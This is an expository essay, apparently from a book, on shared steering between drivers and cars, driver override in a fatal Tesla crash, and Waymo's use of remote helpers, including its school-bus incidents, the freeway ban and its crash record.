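Much of the conflict between driver and car over steering occurs because the car lacks information about what the driver is trying to do. Lane-keeping guidance, for example, resists a driver who wants to leave the lane. Abbink and colleagues report that in an experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie, drivers with guidance hit more obstacles placed in the middle of the path than drivers without it.

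Linking the guidance to the indicator solves this only for drivers who remember to signal. The Delft researchers instead had the car compare the driver's force on the wheel with the free space around the car. If the driver pushed towards a free lane, the guidance gave way and then helped steer into that lane. To drivers, this felt like pushing the car over a small hill, which was lower if they had signalled. They could change lanes comfortably and still have the benefits of lane-keeping guidance.

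Force on the wheel is fairly clear evidence of a driver's intent, but it comes late. Drivers usually check a mirror or turn their heads before changing lanes, and they may speed up to overtake or ease off the accelerator before a turn. Brain4Cars, a project by Ashesh Jain, Ashutosh Saxena and colleagues at Cornell and Stanford in 2015 and 2016, used such signs to predict turns and lane changes. The researchers recorded ten people over 1,900 kilometres of everyday driving, with one camera on the driver's face and another on the road. Their software combined head movements with the car's speed, the available lanes and a map of upcoming junctions.

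Their first model predicted manoeuvres more than three seconds ahead. About 77 per cent of its predictions were correct, and it caught 71 per cent of the manoeuvres. A later version, based on a neural network, raised these figures to about 90 and 87 per cent. That would be good enough for timing blind-spot warnings, but it is less reassuring for steering, because the car would still resist about one manoeuvre in eight, and a driver who checks her mirror may decide to stay in her lane.

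The car can also measure how firmly the driver is steering. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) describes a simulator experiment in which 18 people wore forearm sensors that recorded muscle activity. Guidance that adjusted to this activity reduced their workload and risk of leaving the lane, compared with both fixed guidance and none. It helped whether or not they were distracted. With fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel. A loose grip can therefore mean the driver agrees with the car or isn't paying attention, and the car should respond differently to each.

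### Override and the Texas crash

In most driver assistance systems on sale, any strong input from the driver, such as a firm turn of the wheel or a press of the accelerator, overrides the car. UN rules for Level 3 cars set conditions on which inputs count, but the principle is similar. Override is simple and keeps the driver in charge when the car is wrong, but a strong input takes effect even when it is accidental or mistaken.

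A crash that killed a woman in her home in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 involved an override of this kind. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary notice dated 15 July, the driver of a Tesla Model 3 had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Data from the car indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The street had a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit and ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right. The car went straight on and hit the house at more than 70 mph (113 km/h).

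ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) identified the victim as 76-year-old Marta Avila. Police arrested the driver for manslaughter on 1 July, and he had not entered a plea by mid-July. He had said the car was in self-driving mode. His statement and the NTSB's finding can both be true, because the system was engaged and he overrode it. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its notice doesn't explain why he pressed the accelerator.

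Shared control would resist a full press of the accelerator. Delft's haptic pedal became harder to press as the car approached a vehicle ahead, so the driver could feel the system opposing her input before it took effect. Software with a map could stiffen the pedal in the same way as the car neared the end of a street. This might stop a driver who had pressed the wrong pedal, but not one determined to accelerate. A car that blocked the acceleration entirely could prevent more crashes, but it could also trap a driver who needed to get out of a lorry's way.

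### Responsibility for a shared wheel

When a driver overrides the car, the car's data can show when the driver took control. When the driver and the car share the steering, both are always steering, so a crash investigator would have to work out how much each contributed. Sensors make this possible because they can record the driver's torque and the motor's torque separately, but that record would not determine who is responsible for the crash.

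If a car swerves into oncoming traffic and the driver fails to stop it, her lawyers may struggle to argue that she had no choice when the steering motor was weak enough to overpower. Yet in the emergency experiment, most drivers with the strong setting and some with the weak one crashed in that situation. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" would fit a driver who takes the blame because she could, in principle, have overpowered the motor. Regulators could reduce this risk by judging a system on how many ordinary drivers correct it within a second or two, as well as on its maximum torque.

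### Leaning on the guidance

Drivers may also use steering guidance to take more risks. In the simulator experiment reported in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, people drove about 7 km/h faster with continuous guidance than without it. They did not speed up significantly when the guidance worked only near the edge of the lane, or when continuous guidance was altered for speeds of 130 km/h and above. De Winter and colleagues explain that the altered guidance gradually weakened as the car went faster. The design of the guidance can therefore discourage speeding.

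The effect on skill is less clear. De Winter cites research on learning movements in which physically guiding people did not help them learn and sometimes hindered them. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Cyber Racing Coach*, they designed shared steering to teach people to drive at the limits of a car's grip, as in racing or emergency swerves. A coach wants the pupil to manage without help eventually, but a carmaker has no such reason to withdraw everyday assistance.

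Abbink and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that they had little evidence about trust, overreliance and skill over the long term. In the 2022 debate, the evidence still came mainly from simulators. Sebastiaan Petermeijer, the third participant, warned that a driver with her hands on a shared wheel may still not be paying attention. That would be hard to detect, because her hands would keep responding to the motor.

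Petermeijer proposes a compromise in which driver and car trade control where the road is simple and the car can give plenty of notice, and share it where the car's limits are hard to predict. In a test-track comparison he cites, the automation steered too close to a parked car. Drivers preferred correcting it through a shared wheel to switching it off and taking over, even though they had to push against the motor. Abbink also accepts part of the case for trading control, and would stop sharing the wheel once automation is reliable enough for carmakers to take responsibility whenever it is on.

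## Waymo and the move from a driver to remote helpers

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs a driverless (Level 4) taxi service, in which nobody in the car has to steer, supervise or answer a takeover request. Google first planned a motorway system that would hand control back to a driver, but dropped that plan after filming its own employees using the technology.

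### Google's commuters

Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to staff volunteers in the autumn of 2012 for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers merged onto the freeway by hand, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They signed forms promising to pay attention all the time, and they knew a camera was filming them. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, later said that Google had recruited dozens of people with long commutes and would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules (Crider, 2020).

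The volunteers found their commutes less tiring, and one said she suddenly had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But another turned round at 65 mph (105 km/h) to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Krafcik showed reporters some of the footage in 2017. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports that it showed people napping, putting on make-up and fiddling with their phones. "It's hard to take over because they have lost contextual awareness," Krafcik said. He said the company gave up on handoffs a couple of days after the nap. DSHR (2026), a technology blog, repeats an account from two former Google engineers that employees also climbed into the back seat.

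Waymo had a commercial reason to tell this story, since its rivals were selling systems that relied on a driver. It released clips and anecdotes instead of counts, so we don't know how many volunteers behaved like this. It also dated the trials to 2012 in some accounts and 2013 in others. Still, the behaviour resembles what researchers later recorded among Tesla owners, and Google's volunteers had more reason than most owners to be careful.

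Waymo removed handoffs from its product, but they still happened in testing. In June 2018, three months after the Uber crash in Tempe, a Waymo minivan hit the median of a freeway in Mountain View. Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* reports that the lone safety driver seemed to doze off after about an hour and switched off the software by touching the accelerator. The car sounded a bell to signal that it was in manual mode, but he did not respond.

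### How a car gets help

People in offices still help Waymo's cars. The industry distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice, from remote driving, in which that person steers and brakes. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the helpers at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish and Waymo's helpers do not follow any car.

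Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and a letter to Senator Edward Markey from Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, describe what happens instead:

1. The car's software encounters something ambiguous. Waymo's example is a construction site where the cones are in an unusual pattern and the software can't tell which lane they close. The car may ask for help even when it could confidently proceed.
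2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free helper who has qualified to answer that type of question.
3. The helper sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. She can rewind the video to see how the scene developed.
4. She answers. Depending on the question, she may confirm a fact, mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path around an obstacle.
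5. The car compares her answer with what its sensors now detect, and follows, delays or rejects it.
6. She returns to a pool of helpers and waits for a question from another car.

The car itself decides throughout whether to keep driving or stay stopped. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride into that path. McNamara says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies, for example because the obstacle has moved.

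### Why the car keeps control

The table shows how far a car travels during Waymo's typical transmission delays and during a five-second wait for an answer. The five seconds are an illustration, because Waymo says only that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

| | Delay | Distance at 48 km/h | Distance at 105 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal one way, US helper | 0.15 s | 2 m | 4 m |
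| Signal one way, helper abroad | 0.25 s | 3 m | 7 m |
| Waiting five seconds for an answer | 5 s | 67 m | 146 m |

Nobody could prevent a collision under those conditions, and Waymo doesn't ask its remote helpers to. The delay matters less when a helper is asked which lane the cones close, because the answer will probably still be true five seconds later.

Remote driving is far more sensitive to delay than remote assistance. A person steering from abroad over Waymo's connection would see the road as it was a quarter of a second earlier, and each correction would take another quarter of a second to reach the car. At 105 km/h, the car would travel about 15 metres in that half second, not including the distance it covered while the person reacted.

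Companies therefore restrict remote driving to very low speeds or avoid it. Tesla told Markey that its remote operators may take direct control as a last resort, once a robotaxi has slowed to 2 mph (3 km/h) or less. They may then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder. A helper can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

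Keeping control in the car also protects against a lost connection. Waymo designs its cars to find somewhere to pull over if that happens, and Aurora requires that a lorry stay safe even if nobody responds. The vehicle needs a person only to continue its journey, as in the best defence of Level 3.

### Seventy helpers for three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one helper for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. A more experienced Event Response Team, which works only in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing.

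These figures limit how much help the cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was then providing about 400,000 rides a week, so its helpers could spend an average of at most 106 seconds on each ride. They can't be watching every car for its whole journey. But McNamara says that an exchange typically lasts only seconds. If each one took ten seconds, the same staff could answer about ten questions per ride, so the low staffing doesn't prove that the cars rarely need help.

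### A narrower view than a driver's

A remote helper has some advantages over a driver who gets a takeover request. She is at her desk expecting questions, and Waymo bans personal devices from the room. She can replay what just happened, and she doesn't have to find the pedals or steady a moving car.

Waymo's remote helper starts with no situation awareness. She joins a scene she has never seen, in a city she may never have visited, and has seconds to make sense of it. Bainbridge's plant operators, by contrast, could come in early. A driver who looks up from a book has at least felt the car slow down and may have noticed a siren, but the helper has to work out from a screen which movements matter. Waymo measures its helpers partly on how quickly they handle requests, which gives them a reason not to linger.

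The car's question also directs the helper's attention. If the car asks which lane the cones close, she will look at the cones and may not notice a worker further on who is waving traffic to a stop. If the car doesn't ask anything, she sees nothing. Like the software pilot's human crewmates, she depends on a machine to identify what she needs to know and send it to her.

### School buses in Austin

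Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a Waymo's encounter with a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The empty Waymo was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop.

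Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the helper replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The software had handled the situation better than the four drivers who had already gone past. It correctly stopped the car, flagged the uncertainty and sent a remote helper a query about the deciding fact. The helper answered wrongly, which led the car to commit a traffic offence.

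Waymo guards against bad advice by letting the car reject it. This works well for a proposed path, because the sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. It works much less well for a question like this one, which the car sent because its software had not settled the answer. One remedy would be to keep the car waiting after a "yes" and require a second helper to confirm a "no" before the car moved. The car might then hold up traffic for another minute, but that is a minor problem compared with the risk of hitting a child.

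The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or explained why the helper answered "No". Cars passing between the Waymo and the bus may have briefly hidden the stop arms, but that is only a guess.

This mistake does not explain the other cases, however. Austin's school district has counted at least 19 times that a Waymo broke the law around a school bus, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025, and Waymo recalled 3,067 cars that December to update their software, so it evidently considered the software at least part of the problem. The January incident came a month after the recall, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another on 25 March. The safety researcher Phil Koopman concluded that the recall had not fully fixed the problem (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

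### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that by June 2026 the company had told federal regulators of more than a dozen cases in which its cars entered closed freeway work zones. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May, and it gradually resumed them from late July after making changes.

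On 5 November 2026, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. In a video, an officer swerves in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo had offered these rides only in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).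 Waymo said that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The department wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no date for lifting the ban.

These events show the limits of relying on the car to ask for help. Waymo's own example of a good question is about cones that close a lane. But if the software misreads a closure and doesn't flag any uncertainty, it won't send a question, and no driver is there to see the cones and brake. That three cars entered the same closure also suggests that a flaw in shared software can cause the same mistake across a fleet, whereas human drivers tend to make different mistakes. In principle, a fleet operator could prevent such repeats by routing all other cars away from a closure as soon as one enters it.

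Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. They have the same supervising job that Google's volunteers did badly while commuting.

### A car with no one to wave at

Police officers and road workers usually manage traffic by signalling to drivers. When the driver's seat is empty, they have three other ways to get a message to the car.

The car may interpret the signal itself. Waymo says its software can follow a crossing guard's directions, and it also has to interpret cones and signs. The road crew does not have to prepare anything, but the method fails if the software misunderstands, and the officer may not know that this has happened. The officer on Interstate 280 ended up using a patrol car as a barrier.

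Officers can instead talk to Waymo's Event Response Team, which can also act when there is no driver to do so. NTSB investigators report that after a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a helper in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

Finally, an officer can get in and drive. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer doing this at the scene of a shooting in Austin. The officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car, then nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automation and drive to a nearby garage. The whole episode took less than three minutes. That is quick compared with a tow, but it is a long delay if an ambulance is waiting to get through. A human driver could have moved as soon as the officer shouted.

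It also depends on officers knowing the procedure. They too are taking over from the car in a handoff, and they have never driven it. A 2024 bulletin from the Culver City Police Department in California refers officers to a Waymo guidebook in the watch commanders' office, which is little use to an officer already standing beside the car.

### The crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. Waymo estimates the human figures by applying the average crash rate of human drivers in each area to its mileage there. It counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault.

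An independent study found a smaller but still large difference. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, because companies like Waymo must also report much smaller bumps. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate works out to about 64 crashes over the roughly 50 million miles studied.

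Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the data come from 2021 to 2024 and that Austin was the only one of the four cities where Waymo did worse than human drivers. The IIHS researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes involving automated vehicles, for reasons such as duplication, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). They could not calculate crash rates for most other companies because those companies don't publish their mileage.

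This is better evidence than Tesla's figures for Autopilot, because no driver is there to prevent the car's crashes or to take over just before impact. It shows that a car with no one on board ready to take control can crash much less often than the average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the figures don't show that the car drives better than a sober, attentive driver.

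We also can't tell from these results how much of the benefit comes from removing the driver. Waymo's cars differ from a Tesla or a Ford in their sensors, software and choice of roads, and nobody has compared the same car with and without a person supervising it. The results also include whatever the remote helpers contributed. Most of the distance was probably on ordinary streets, since passengers had been using freeways for less than a year, so the record is weak evidence of freeway safety. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that the software keeps changing too, so older miles may be poor evidence of how safe today's cars are.

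Deaths are too rare to compare reliably. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023, according to the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety in a Verge article on Waymo's record. At that rate of deaths per mile, one would expect three or four deaths in Waymo's total mileage.

Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that happens to cause no harm. Waymo's injury figures would not include the cars that entered the closure on Route 101 or passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. Even if Waymo is right about its crash rate, California can be right to keep the company's cars off the freeway until they recognise closures.

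### What the companies keep secret

Markey's office wrote to seven companies about their helpers in February 2026. All seven refused to disclose how often helpers intervene, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report also criticises Waymo for having about half of its helpers overseas, with local driving licences instead of American ones. None of the other six companies has helpers overseas. The report notes that delays vary widely between companies and that no federal standard limits them. It argues that the Austin bus case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that cars will ignore dangerous advice. Markey has called for an NHTSA investigation and is preparing legislation.

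The objection to overseas staff is weaker than it looks, because the extra tenth of a second for a signal from the Philippines is small compared with the seconds a helper takes to answer, and Waymo says it trains those helpers in local US road rules. The helper who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan, and the car was standing still. That makes the two causes Markey's office asks about, a missing US licence and a slow connection, unlikely. The helper could have known the rule and still misread the picture.

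The complaint about secrecy is much stronger. Waymo replied that the number of requests is a trade secret and a poor measure of its software, since the car resolves most of them alone. That is fair, but Markey had also asked how often a helper's input changes the car's plan, and Waymo withheld that too. An outside audit that Waymo commissioned in 2025 confirmed that its helpers give advice and do not drive, but the public still doesn't know how often that advice is wrong. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can judge whether the wrong answer in Austin was unusual or whether helpers regularly make such mistakes because they have only just seen the road.
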